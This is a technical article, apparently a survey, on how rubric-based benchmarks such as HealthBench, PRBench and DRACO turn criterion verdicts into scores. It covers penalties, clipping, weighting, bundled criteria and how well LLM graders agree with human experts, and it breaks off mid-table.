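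An empty answer doesn't always score exactly 0 under S ÷ P either. *OPD Before RL* (2026) reproduces part of a HealthBench rubric about neck pain from looking at a phone. One criterion subtracts 5 points if the answer "Does not advise on seeking professional help" when certain symptoms worsen. An empty answer triggers this criterion because it penalises an omission. The two positive criteria printed with it are worth 9 and 6 points, so on these three criteria alone an empty answer would score −5/15, or −0.33.

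The neck-pain criterion could instead have been a positive one that rewards the advice. Such choices of wording change S ÷ P. For example, suppose the −8 criterion for invented information in the insulin rubric becomes "Contains no invented information", worth +8. P rises from 22 to 30 and N falls from 10 to 2. The answer with the invented test result now loses no points but doesn't earn the 8, so S is 12 and S ÷ P rises from 0.18 to 12/30 = 0.40. An empty answer rises from 0 to 8/30 = 0.27 because it contains no invented information. The full-range score of the flawed answer stays at (12 + 2)/32 = 0.44.

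*PRBench* gives this as one reason for proposing the full-range formula, which it calls "min-normalized" scoring. It still uses S ÷ P for its headline results, and its rubric writers always describe something present in the answer, good or bad, so that the wording varies less. This combination seems better for a published score because, with consistent wording, 0 on the S ÷ P scale means that the answer earned no more points than it lost. If a rubric mixes both kinds of wording, the full-range score is safer.

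### Categories and rubrics with penalties only

Benchmarks often break a score down by category, and there S ÷ P can fail completely. Inspect Evals tags each criterion in the insulin rubric as accuracy, safety or communication and can calculate S ÷ P within each category. For the answer with the invented test result:

| Category | Criteria | S ÷ P |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | +5 met, −8 triggered | −3/5 = −0.60 |
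| Safety | +7 met, +4 missed | 7/11 = 0.64 |
| Communication | +6 missed, −2 avoided | 0/6 = 0 |

The three category scores average about 0.01, while the score for the whole rubric is 0.18. Averaging the category scores doesn't give the overall score because each category has its own denominator. The 8-point penalty also lowers the accuracy score much more than the overall score, because it is divided by 5 positive points instead of 22.

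If the accuracy category contained only the penalty, P would be 0 and we could not divide by it. Some questions in *PRBench* have only negative criteria in a category. *PRBench* therefore compares categories by the full-range score, which still works because its denominator is then N.

The grading program described in *Autorubric* normally uses S ÷ P, but when a rubric has no positive criteria it uses 1 + S ÷ N, the full-range formula with P set to 0. An answer starts at 1 and loses an amount proportional to the penalty for each fault. If the insulin rubric had only its two penalties, an answer that invents a test result would score 1 − 8/10 = 0.2, and an empty answer would score 1. That is reasonable for a checklist of faults, but these scores shouldn't be averaged with ordinary rubric scores, where an empty answer gets 0.

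The switch can also happen by accident. Suppose a rubric has one criterion worth +5 and one worth −5, and an answer meets neither, so it scores 0. If the grader gives "cannot assess" for the positive criterion, and the program leaves such criteria out, only the penalty remains and the score jumps to 1. If the grader also gives "cannot assess" for the penalty, no criteria are left and the program returns 0.

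### Clipping, before or after averaging

S ÷ P can't rise above 1, but it falls below 0 whenever an answer loses more points than it earns. Many benchmarks therefore clip their scores, replacing anything below 0 with 0 and anything above 1 with 1. Clipping before averaging can produce a different average than clipping afterward.

If a model scores 0.6 on one question and −0.4 on another, its average is 0.1, which clipping leaves unchanged. Clipping each score before averaging turns −0.4 into 0 and raises the average to 0.3. This early clipping never lowers an average of S ÷ P. It raises the average by the total size of the negative scores divided by the number of answers, here 0.4 ÷ 2 = 0.2, so models with occasional terrible answers gain most. It can also change rankings. A model that scores 0.2 on both questions averages 0.2 either way, which puts it above the first model without early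 clipping but below it with early clipping.

Published accounts of HealthBench differ on whether scores are clipped before or after averaging. Inspect Evals allows negative scores for individual answers and clips only the final average. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026), which restates the official procedure, describes the same order, as does *PRBench*, which follows HealthBench's method. But *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) prints pseudocode that clips each answer's score. The first three are almost certainly right. Following the pseudocode would make the final score too high whenever some answers score below 0, so it couldn't be fairly compared with official scores.

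According to *InclusionMed* (2026), a newer version, HealthBench Professional, also adjusts each answer's score for length, then averages the adjusted scores and clips only the final mean.

Clipping the final average rarely matters, because it only has an effect when the average is negative. A negative average is plausible on the HealthBench Hard subset, where Inspect Evals lists an original result of 0.02 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. If two weaker models averaged −0.05 and −0.20, both would get a published score of 0, although the second is clearly worse.

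The DRACO benchmark clips each answer's score before averaging, which keeps one answer from dominating the result. This is useful because its penalties can be very large. In most subjects they run from −10 to −25, but Zhong and colleagues report penalties of up to −500 for dangerous medical recommendations, while no positive criterion is worth more than 20. Suppose a medical task has 200 positive points and an answer earns all of them but also contains a −500 recommendation. S ÷ P is then (200 − 500)/200 = −1.5. That recommendation would lower the average over DRACO's 100 tasks by 2.5 percentage points without clipping, and by 1 point with it. However, clipping also removes the difference between a −250 and a −500 penalty in this example, because any penalty of 200 points or more brings the score to 0.

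Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues (2026), in *MA-Bench*, argue against clipping. Their benchmark asks models to turn a packet of documents into a brief for military planners, and its negative criteria describe specific wrong moves, such as treating an uncertain intelligence assessment as fact. They object that a floor at zero would hide the very mistakes that the negative criteria are there to catch. They illustrate the scale with four criteria worth +9, +5, +2 and −9:

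| Brief | S ÷ P |
|---|---|
| Meets the first two, avoids the mistake | 14/16 = 0.875 |
| Meets all three, makes the mistake | 7/16 = 0.44 |
| Meets nothing, makes the mistake | −9/16 = −0.56 |

If scores could not go below zero, the last brief would score the same as a blank page, although a planner would much prefer the blank page. This argument applies to single briefs, not to the averages of the twenty models tested. Those range from 0.30 to 0.57, so clipping them at zero would change nothing.

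Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues convert scores to a bounded scale, such as 0 to 100 or letter grades, only for reports that need one, and they keep the originals. They also count the wrong moves separately, because one critical mistake may matter more to a commander than the points it loses. Most benchmarks would do better to follow this approach, leaving the scores of single answers unclipped and converting at the end. DRACO is an exception because its largest penalties are far out of proportion to its positive points. Whether a grave fault should fail an answer outright is a separate question about safety gates.

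During training, clipping each reward at 0 gives all answers with negative totals the same reward, so the model doesn't learn which of them are less bad.

### Criteria marked in degrees

When a grader gives marks on a scale, the formulas still work if the program converts each mark to a number between 0 and 1 and uses it in place of the verdict vᵢ.

In *An Inspectable LLM Council for Multi-Model Research Answer Aggregation*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) reuse DRACO's rubrics in this way. Their grader marks each criterion from 0 (absent) to 4 (fully present). In their worked example, two positive criteria worth 10 and 5 points get marks of 4 and 2, and a negative criterion worth −10 gets a 3. Dividing each mark by 4 gives degrees of 1, 0.5 and 0.75, so S = 10 + 2.5 − 7.5 = 5. The positive points add up to P = 15, so the score is 5/15, or 33.3 on a scale with a maximum of 100.

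DRACO's own procedure would require a yes or no on each criterion, and the score would depend on how strict the grader is. If the grader counted a 3 as "met", the answer would earn 10 points, lose 10 and score 0. If the grader required a 4, the answer would keep its 10 points and score 67. Marking in degrees makes these jumps smaller, which helps when many criteria are borderline.

It also means the results can't be compared directly with the original ones. The best system that Zhong and colleagues tested scored 70.5 on DRACO, using yes-or-no verdicts and with negative task scores set to 0. The system that Wu and colleagues built scored 70.98, using five-level marks and with negative scores kept. The two studies also used different graders, and only the systems tested by Zhong and colleagues could search the web.

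Benchmarks use different scales. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026), which tests reasoning about laboratory procedures, uses only 0, 1 and 2, because a coarse scale should make the grader's marks more stable. *Dr.Credit* (2026) converts five levels to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 for one of its tests. These conversions assume that the steps between levels are equally large. An answer that names a drug but gives no dose may deserve half the points for a criterion about treatment, or almost none, but the scale fixes the fraction for partial answers in advance for every criterion.

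A degree can be negative. In *Patient-specific rubric-based evaluation of large language models across longitudinal cancer care* (2026), some criteria give 1 for "met", 0.5 for "partial", 0 for an omission and −0.5 for an error. The program divides 100 points equally among the criteria that apply. Seven criteria applied to one answer, which met one, partly met three and omitted three. It scored (100 ÷ 7) × (1 + 3 × 0.5) = 35.71. If one of the omissions had been an error, the score would have been 28.57. This design can score a wrong statement lower than an omission without a separate list of faults, but it deducts half a criterion's points for every error, however dangerous the error is.

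Some systems use the grader's probability that an answer meets a criterion as the degree to which it does. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) does this with HealthBench criteria during training, much as Huynh and colleagues did when they graded essays. A degree of 0.5 then means the grader is unsure whether the answer meets the criterion, whereas on a five-level scale it means the grader thinks the answer half meets it. Both values enter the score calculation in the same way, so a paper should state which one it uses.

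### Averaging questions or pooling points

A benchmark also has to combine the scores of many questions. It can average them, or it can divide the total points the model earned across all questions by the total it could have earned.

Suppose a model earns 10 of 40 points on one question and 9 of 10 on another. Its scores of 0.25 and 0.90 average to 0.575. Pooling the points gives 19 of 50, or only 0.38, because the first question then has four times the weight of the second. A second model that earns 20 of 40 and 5 of 10 scores 0.50 under either method, so it ranks below the first model under averaging but above it under pooling.

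HealthBench averages the scores of its conversations, so each conversation counts equally. *LIFESEARCH* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) does the same for 203 research tasks with 4,014 criteria, so that tasks with longer rubrics don't count more. This is usually the right choice, because a rubric's length mostly reflects how finely its writer divided the question, and users care just as much about the answers to questions with short rubrics.

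The drawback is that a single criterion then counts for much more in a short rubric than in a long one. DRACO's rubrics have between 16 and 77 criteria. If all criteria in a task had equal points, one wrong verdict would change the task's score by 6.3 percentage points in the shortest rubric and 1.3 in the longest.

Pooling makes sense when a reader wants to count the criteria themselves. *FinFIRST* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents that look up financial information, has 123 questions and 701 criteria. One of its scores is the share of all 701 criteria that the agent meets, counting each criterion equally. Another is the share of points earned. Each question is worth 100 points, so pooling the points gives the same result as averaging the question scores.

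Averaging also gives more influence to subjects with more questions. DRACO has 20 finance tasks and 6 law tasks, so finance makes up 20 percent of the average and law 6 percent. Finance rubrics are also longer than most, so if DRACO pooled its criteria and ignored their points, finance would make up 24 percent of the total (953 criteria) and law 5 percent (199 criteria).

When a model answers each question several times, the scores for each question are averaged first. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues collected three briefs per scenario from most models and five from some, and they average the scores within each scenario before averaging across the ten scenarios. BenchBench-Protocol averages ten attempts at each task. It also calculates the expected score of the best of several attempts, which is higher and measures how good the model's answer could be if someone picked out the best one.

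### What a paper must state

Even benchmarks that share the formula S ÷ P differ in their other choices.

| Scoring procedure | Marks | Score of one answer | Clipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | Yes or no | S ÷ P | After averaging |
| PRBench, headline score | Yes or no | S ÷ P | After averaging |
| DRACO | Yes or no | S ÷ P | Each answer |
| DRACO rubrics as reused in the LLM Council paper | 0 to 4 | S ÷ P | None |
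| MA-Bench | Yes or no | S ÷ P | None |
| Autorubric software | Yes or no, or levels | S ÷ P, or 1 + S ÷ N if P is 0 | Each answer |
| Reward in the Scale AI training study | Yes or no | (S + N) ÷ (P + N) | Not needed |

To let others recompute a score, a paper has to state:

- the points of every criterion, with their signs, and the value of each level if the grader uses a scale;
- the formula for a single answer, including what happens when a rubric has no positive points;
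- how the program treats "cannot assess", failed requests and runs that time out. For the tests in *InclusionMed*, runs that were still invalid after retries counted as failures and stayed in the denominator;
- whether it clips, and whether this comes before or after any length adjustment and the averaging;
- how it combines repeated answers, and whether it then averages the questions or pools the points;
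- where it rounds. Wu and colleagues round each task's score to one decimal place before averaging, which can move their final average by at most 0.05 points.

A paper that reports a margin of error should also state which kind of variation the margin covers. The margin of 0.3 points on DRACO's best score reflects only differences between five rounds of grading the same answers. MA-Bench's intervals, about 8 points either way on a 100-point scale, reflect the choice of scenarios. DRACO's narrower margin therefore doesn't mean its scores would vary less on new tasks.

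Publishing the full list of verdicts together with the points, as Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues do, is most useful because it lets others apply a different formula. They can't do this from the final average alone, because converting an average of S ÷ P into an average full-range score requires P, N and the model's score for every question. If a program has clipped the scores of individual answers, readers also can't tell from the clipped scores how far below zero the originals were.

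## What do weights, overlaps and bundled criteria do to the score?

Adding up points lets an answer make up for missing one criterion by meeting another. In the insulin rubric, an answer that explains why the woman needs insulin (5 points) and addresses her fear of needles (6) earns 11 points. An answer that explains how to monitor her blood sugar (7) and tells her to ask a professional about doses (4) also earns 11, even if a doctor would consider one of the answers better.

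This becomes a problem when minor merits add up to more than an essential one. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France. In a simplified version, the rubric has one point each for the correct city, a heading and a friendly closing. A wrong answer with a heading and a friendly closing scores 0.67, while the single word "Paris" scores 0.33. Making the correct city worth 3 points fixes this, because the wrong answer then scores 0.4 and "Paris" scores 0.6. But enough minor criteria can still outweigh the correct city. If the rubric had two more one-point criteria about style and the wrong answer met them, it would win again with 4 of 7 points.

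*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows that a serious omission can have little effect on a rubric score. The researchers edited a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the score changed. Naming a specific item without discussing it raised the score by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, no more than a harmless paraphrase changed it. The researchers then grouped the same criteria so that an answer earned a group's points only by meeting every criterion in it. Naming an item no longer raised the score (−0.3), but deleting the key advice still lowered it by only 0.8, perhaps because many answers had already failed the group that contained it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) also limits how far minor criteria can make up for missed essential ones, by counting the minor criteria only once an answer has met the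 essential ones.

### Overlapping criteria

Suppose the baker's rubric has four criteria worth 5 points each: yeast makes carbon dioxide, gluten traps it, warmth speeds up the yeast, and kneading develops the gluten. Each fact is worth 25 percent of the score. The baker then adds a fifth criterion, "Says that the gas comes from yeast", also worth 5 points. The first fact now counts twice and is worth 40 percent, while each of the others is worth 20 percent. An answer that lacks only the first fact drops from 0.75 to 0.60, and an answer that lacks only the fact about warmth rises from 0.75 to 0.80, although neither answer has changed.

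Overlapping penalties distort the score even more under S ÷ P, because penalties don't add to the denominator. The answer that invented a test result scored 4/22, or 0.18. With a second −8 criterion for the same invention, it would score −4/22, or −0.18. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (2026) therefore tells its rubric writers not to penalise the same error in more than one criterion.

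Criteria can be related without being redundant. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests treating a criterion as redundant if removing it would change only the distribution of points, not what the rubric checks. "The code compiles" and "the code passes the tests" are both worth keeping, even though code has to compile before it can pass.

*Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from several roles and removes only exact duplicates, on the grounds that a point several roles raise independently is probably important. That may be true, but a point's weight then depends on how many roles happened to mention it. Merging the overlapping criteria into one and giving it more points would make the same judgment explicit.

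A program can also correct for overlap by lowering the weights of criteria whose verdicts are correlated. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) multiply equal weights by Σ^(−1/2), where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's verdicts. If two criteria correlate at 0.9 and vary as much as a third, independent one, each gets 0.73 times the third's weight. Together they count 1.45 times as much as the third instead of twice as much, so the method removes only part of the double counting.

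In four tests of how often the rubric score picked the better of two answers, these weights beat equal weights by 2.5 to 3.7 percentage points and beat weights assigned by a language model by about 1 point. Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no such benefit when they kept the criteria and verdicts fixed and applied the correction to scores that already had model-assigned weights. Accuracy fell by 1.0 point with one grader and rose by 0.27 points with another. The correction probably helps little once a rubric has few overlaps, and removing overlaps by hand is easier to explain to readers.

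### Bundled criteria

A bundled criterion puts several requirements into one line. The table shows the points an answer earns for two requirements, A and B, depending on how the rubric combines them.

| The answer contains | "A and B", 10 points | A and B separately, 5 points each | "A or B", 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Only one | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a model includes each of two requirements 70 percent of the time, independently of the other, it averages 4.9 points on a 10-point criterion that requires both, 7 if the criterion is split into two equal parts, and 9.1 if either requirement is enough. Joining two faults with "or" in a penalty has the opposite effect and lowers the average score, because a single fault triggers the full penalty instead of the half it would trigger after a split.

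In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) first had language models search the rubrics of three medical benchmarks for eight kinds of flaw, including bundling. The table gives the rates that GPT-5.4 found in HealthBench Professional and GLM-5.3 Flash found in MentalHealthBench. A "low signal" rubric gives nearly the same score to answers of clearly different quality.

| Flaw | HealthBench Professional | MentalHealthBench |
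|---|---|---|
| Bundled requirements | 29.6% of criteria | 3.6% of criteria |
| Missing criterion | 97.7% of rubrics | 64.0% of rubrics |
| Low signal | 89.7% of rubrics | 28.7% of rubrics |

GLM-5.3 Flash also found redundant criteria in 8.8 percent of MentalHealthBench's rubrics. In a sample of 200 rubrics, it and a second model agreed that criteria were redundant in only 2.5 percent.

The high rate of missing criteria isn't surprising, since HealthBench Professional has only about two criteria per conversation (1,135 for 525). The other rates are less reliable. Across five models, the share of HealthBench Professional rubrics flagged as low-signal ranged from 12.4 to 89.7 percent, and the share of criteria flagged as bundled ranged from 11.4 to 29.6 percent. The models' average kappa for flagging flaws was between 0.08 and 0.30, depending on the flaw, although they agreed well (0.74 to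 0.88) on whether answers met the criteria. A majority of the five flagged 11.3 percent of criteria as bundled and 89.1 percent of rubrics as missing something. Models can also miss obvious bundles. About 12 percent of MentalHealthBench's criteria contain "at least one of the following" or "all of the following", but the two models that checked them flagged only about 6 percent of these as bundled.

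The second part of the study is more convincing, because it doesn't depend on these flags. Dixit and Hosseini used the same set phrases to find bundled criteria in HealthBench Professional, then split each one into separate criteria and divided its points equally among them. The same graders then re-marked the same answers. Each cell gives a model's average score, in percent, before and after the split.

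| Model | Graded by Qwen3.8 27B | Graded by GLM-5.3 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 → 51.7 | 56.3 → 54.1 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 → 51.2 | 54.2 → 52.3 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 → 44.6 | 47.6 → 46.6 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 → 43.2 | 48.2 → 47.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 → 40.8 | 46.1 → 44.6 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 → 39.6 | 40.5 → 39.9 |

Splitting the bundled criteria lowered scores overall by about two points with the first grader and a little over one with the second. Splitting the "at least one of" criteria lowered scores by 2.4 to 4.5 points, while splitting the "all of" criteria raised them by 1.3 to 2.7. This pattern doesn't suggest that the grader just became stricter, since that would have lowered scores in both cases.

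The six models kept the same ranking under both graders because their scores fell by similar amounts. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, which had answered only some of the questions, two models 0.3 points apart swapped places under one of the graders.

Splitting criteria raised most scores on MentalHealthBench, by up to 1.8 points, because 53 percent of its "at least one of" criteria are penalties, compared with 11 percent in HealthBench Professional. On LiveMedBench, scores changed by less than one point.

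Dixit and Hosseini recommend that benchmark authors write bundled requirements as separate criteria. This is good advice for most "all of" lists, but not for "at least one of" lists. If any of three drugs would be a suitable treatment, an answer that names one of them deserves full points, but it would get only a third of the points if the criterion were split. Dixit and Hosseini acknowledge that the two-point drop therefore doesn't prove the original scores were too high. Only clinicians can judge which lists contain real alternatives.

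### Ways of setting the weights

Replacing experts' points with equal points often changes a ranking very little. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of AI agents on investment-banking work, gives each criterion 1, 3, 5 or 10 points. When all criteria counted equally, no model moved more than one place, and Kendall's tau between the old and new rankings was 0.944. More drastic changes to the weights can affect the ranking more. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) scores Korean essays out of 40 for content, 10 for organisation and 50 for expression. Counting the three equally made two of the four language models swap places, though all four still scored above the students.

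With enough data, a program can learn the weights from people's choices between pairs of answers. *EcomWriteBench* (2026), a benchmark of writing for online shops, compared several ways of setting the weights, using choices that it hadn't used for learning. Scores with equal weights matched people's choices 82.5 percent of the time, compared with 85.2 percent for one learned set of weights for all tasks and 89.0 percent for separate weights for each task.

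When there are no such choices to learn from, a language model can judge which criteria matter more. Yang, Pan and colleagues have a model compare every pair of criteria in both orders, to cancel out any bias toward the one shown first. If the model picks the same criterion both times, that criterion should get a fixed multiple of the other's weight. The program then calculates the weights that best fit all the comparisons. If the multiple is 3 and the model ranks the correct city above both a heading and a friendly closing, the weights are 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. When the comparisons contradict each other too much, the model is shown its earlier reasons and repeats them.

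On six sets of answer pairs, these weights picked the better answer 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points more often than equal weights did. Asking the model for all the weights at once changed accuracy by between −0.9 and +0.8 points. The researchers tuned the method separately for each set, which probably inflates its results a little. They also removed any weights that came with the rubrics, so the test doesn't show whether the method does better than experts. They warn that a model may not know enough medicine to rank medical criteria. The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of criteria, reaching 870 for a rubric with 30.

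*Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives less weight to uncertain verdicts. The grader judges each criterion six times, with the request worded differently each time, and the majority decides. If five of the six verdicts are "met", the average is 0.83, which is 0.17 below the score of 1 for a unanimous "met". The weight is the share of about 2,000 labelled examples in which the grader's average was at least that far from the correct verdict. A unanimous verdict gets a weight of 1. This method, known as conformal weighting, ensures that correct verdicts seldom get very low weights, provided that the labelled examples resemble the new ones.

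It beat equal weights in all 15 combinations of three graders and five sets of answer pairs, by 1.5 to 13.4 percentage points. Part of the gain came from taking a majority of six verdicts, which by itself changed accuracy by −0.2 to +5.7 points.

Conformal weighting is less suitable for a published score because the weights differ from answer to answer. Suppose an answer meets two of three criteria and the verdicts are unanimous, so each criterion has a weight of 1 and the score is 0.67. If the verdict on the failed criterion is less certain and that criterion's weight falls to 0.2, the score rises to 2 ÷ 2.2, or 0.91, although the answer still passes two criteria and fails one. The criteria that are hardest to judge, such as whether an answer is helpful, may also be among the most important.

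Criteria with fixed, equal weights still have unequal influence on the score if the grader judges some of them better than others. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (Fan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a criterion's influence as its weight multiplied by the gap between the grader's average score for answers that truly meet the criterion and its average for answers that don't. If these averages are 0.9 and 0.1 for one criterion and 0.6 and 0.4 for another with the same weight, the first has four times as much influence. Stretching the second criterion's scores can equalize the gaps, but it also magnifies the grader's random errors. With Mistral-7B as the grader, this kind of rescaling reduced the share of answer groups ranked in exactly the right order from 75.3 to 70.3 percent.

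In the same study, the benchmark's own weights did no better overall than equal weights. This is weak evidence about the value of expert weights, because the study defined the correct order of answers by how many criteria each one met, which favours equal weights.

### When equal weights are good enough

Psychologists also face this problem when they predict outcomes, such as students' grades, from several measurements. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compares ways of making such predictions. A *proper* linear model uses the weights that best fit past data, while an *improper* one sets them some other way, for example by making them all equal. The table shows how well three methods' predictions correlated with the actual outcomes.

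| Outcome | Human judges | Equal weights | Fitted weights, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-year grades of 90 graduate students | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Faculty's later ratings of 111 graduate students | 0.19 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Diagnosis of 861 patients as neurotic or psychotic | 0.28 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

Equal weights did better than fitted ones for the students, but worse for the patients, where there was much more data. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need 15 to 20 cases per measurement before they beat equal ones. By that rule, a rubric with ten criteria would need 150 to 200 marked answers to the same question. Fitted weights are therefore practical mainly when many questions share the same criteria.

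Equal weights work well because moderate changes in weights barely affect the order of the totals, as long as the measurements tend to rise together. Suppose one total counts criterion X once and criterion Y twice, and another counts X twice and Y once. If X and Y have equal variance and correlation r, the two totals correlate at (4 + 5r) ÷ (5 + 4r). This is 0.93 when r is 0.5, 0.8 when r is 0, and 0.5 when r is −0.5.

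Dawes's result should therefore hold for a rubric whose criteria mostly reflect the same knowledge, so that an answer which meets one is more likely to meet the others. It is less likely to hold when meeting one criterion makes another harder to meet, as with completeness and brevity. It also fails when one criterion is decisive. For example, roughly equal weights will not give a low enough rank to an answer that recommends a fatal dose but does everything else well.

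Dawes also put all measurements on a common scale first, which rubrics don't do. A criterion that 98 percent of answers meet hardly affects the ranking, even if it is worth as many points as one that half of them meet.

These correlations reflect the order of the totals, not their level. Dawes thought order was enough because most decisions, such as admitting students, mean picking the best from a group. But rubric scores are also reported on their own, and they can change even when the ranking doesn't. In the study of Korean essays, giving all 16 criteria equal weight raised the average scores of the students and the models by 2.0 to 5.4 points out of 100.

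## How closely do automated graders agree with experts?

Well-chosen weights don't help if the grader's verdicts are wrong. Careful benchmark developers therefore have experts mark a sample of the graded answers on the same criteria, then calculate how closely the grader and the experts agree. Because experts also disagree with each other, most studies compare the result with the agreement between experts.

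For *PRBench*, the law and finance benchmark, two experts and three candidate graders marked GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 tasks. *FinResearchBench II* (2026), which tests financial research reports, compared three graders with three analysts on 4,052 verdicts. Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues (2026), who train medical models in *MeditronFO*, wanted to grade HealthBench with Gemma-4-31B, an open Google model, so they tested it on 29,511 verdicts that OpenAI had collected from two to five physicians each.

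| Study and grader | Measure | Grader with experts | Experts with each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| *PRBench*, GPT-4.1 | Kappa | 0.605 | 0.589 |
| *PRBench*, o4-mini | Kappa | 0.603 | 0.589 |
| *PRBench*, Claude Haiku 4.5 | Kappa | 0.535 | 0.589 |
| *FinResearchBench II*, three graders | Kappa | 0.694 | 0.622 |
| HealthBench, Gemma-4-31B | Macro F1 | 0.698 | 0.672 |

Most of these graders match or slightly exceed the yardstick. The small differences in the *PRBench* rows don't mean much, since the experts' macro F1 (0.813) is just above that of GPT-4.1 (0.802) and o4-mini (0.801). The HealthBench check covers only the 34 consensus criteria, whereas nearly all of the benchmark's criteria each apply to a single conversation.

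### One expert or a majority

A grader can seem better than the experts simply because researchers compare it with the experts' majority verdict. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues had four military planners mark 19 criteria on each of ten briefs. The grader, GPT-5.6, agreed with the planners' majority at a kappa of 0.54, while pairs of planners agreed at an average kappa of only 0.43.

These figures aren't comparable. A majority is more reliable than one planner because it outvotes individual mistakes. Suppose the planners and the grader are each right 83 percent of the time and make independent mistakes. The grader would then agree with a single planner on 72 percent of verdicts and with a majority of three on 78 percent. The 0.54 also leaves out the 26 of 190 verdicts on which the planners split two against two, which were probably among the hardest.

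Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also report fairer comparisons, in which the grader's agreement with individual planners averaged 0.40. Its agreement with the majority of three planners was 0.46, compared with 0.52 for the fourth planner. The grader did slightly worse than a typical planner but stayed within the planners' range. Its figures may be slightly too high, because the researchers chose its prompt using the same verdicts.

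Leaving out disputed cases can have an even larger effect on measured agreement. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also had Gemma pick the better of two medical answers. On 1,325 pairs, its kappa with the clinicians' most common choice was 0.36, compared with 0.31 for a clinician judged against the others. On the 576 pairs where all the clinicians agreed, Gemma's kappa was 0.60. A validation study should therefore report how many disputed cases it removed.

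### What "as good as an expert" means

A simple model gives a rough idea of how often experts and graders are wrong. Suppose every criterion has one correct verdict, half of the criteria are met, and everyone makes independent mistakes that are equally likely in either direction. If an expert is right with probability p and a grader with probability g, then

- the kappa between two experts is (2p − 1)²;
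- the kappa between the grader and an expert is (2p − 1)(2g − 1).

The agreement of 0.589 between experts in *PRBench* then implies that each expert is right about 88 percent of the time, and the military planners' 0.43 implies 83 percent. A grader as good as an expert would therefore get roughly one verdict in eight wrong in the first case and one in six in the second.

The model also explains how a grader can agree with experts more than the experts agree with each other. Even a perfect grader would reach a kappa of only 0.77 with a single *PRBench* expert, because the expert makes mistakes. For the financial reports, the figures in the table imply that the graders were right 94 percent of the time and the analysts were right 89 percent of the time.

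These estimates are optimistic if experts and graders share a misconception, because the model counts their shared mistakes as correct verdicts. Some criteria also have no single correct verdict. Two careful doctors can disagree about whether an answer "expresses appropriate uncertainty", and a grader that agrees with only one of them isn't wrong in the usual sense.

Expert-level agreement is often good enough for comparing models over many questions, but it gives much less assurance about whether a single answer failed an important criterion.

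### From verdicts to scores

Two graders can agree with experts about equally well and still produce very different scores. Suppose experts mark 60 of 100 equally weighted criteria as met. Grader A wrongly marks 10 criteria as met and 10 as unmet, while grader B wrongly marks 20 as met. Both agree with the experts on 80 criteria, but A's score is 60% and B's is 80%.

| | Grader A | Grader B |
|---|---|---|
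| Failed criteria marked as met | 10 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| Met criteria marked as not met | 10 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Percent agreement | 80% | 80% |
| Kappa | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Score (experts: 0.60) | 0.60 | 0.80 |

The first row gives the *false credit rate*, the share of truly failed criteria that the grader marks as met, which is 25 percent for A and 50 percent for B. The second row gives the *missed credit rate*, the share of truly met criteria that the grader marks as not met, which is 17 percent for A and 0 for B. A validation study should report both rates, because percent agreement and kappa don't show whether a grader tends to give too much credit or too little.

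Grader A gets the right score here only because its mistakes happen to cancel. If a share m of the criteria is truly met, a grader with false credit rate F and missed credit rate M gives a score of m(1 − M) + (1 − m)F. With A's rates, an answer that should score 0.90 gets 0.775, and one that should score 0.30 gets 0.425. Grader A therefore understates the difference between good and bad answers, even though its average error is zero on answers that should score 0.60.

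Agreement measures also count every verdict equally, while a score weights verdicts by points. In the military benchmark, the grader agreed with the planners' majority at a kappa of 0.83 on positive criteria worth 2 points, but only 0.49 on those worth 9. Agreement was lowest, at 0.21, on mistakes that deduct 9 points. The grader marked 45 percent of these as present in the brief, while the planners marked only 9 percent. There were only 22 such verdicts, and confusing wording may explain some of the gap. "Met" on a negative criterion means that the brief made the mistake, and Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues later corrected 13 negative criteria that were worded the opposite way.

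Language models can also misapply criteria worded this way. In a test reported in *Agreement Without Alignment*, a HealthBench criterion required that the answer *not* ask the user for more information. Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that an answer failed because it asked follow-up questions, but then returned the verdict "met".

Checking single verdicts therefore can't replace comparing whole scores with experts' overall marks, as RAND did. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues acknowledge that they have no such comparison. Gemma-4-31B passed the physician check above, yet it gave one model a score 6.9 points higher than OpenAI's grader did on the full HealthBench and 6.4 points lower on the consensus subset.

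### Agreement depends on the answers

Graders may also agree less about good answers than about bad ones. *Autorubric* describes a test in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash graded three "deep research" systems, which search for sources and write long reports. The graders applied 931 criteria to each system's reports.

| System | Percent agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini DeepResearch (highest score) | 75.4% | 0.40 |
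| OpenAI DeepResearch | 77.2% | 0.50 |
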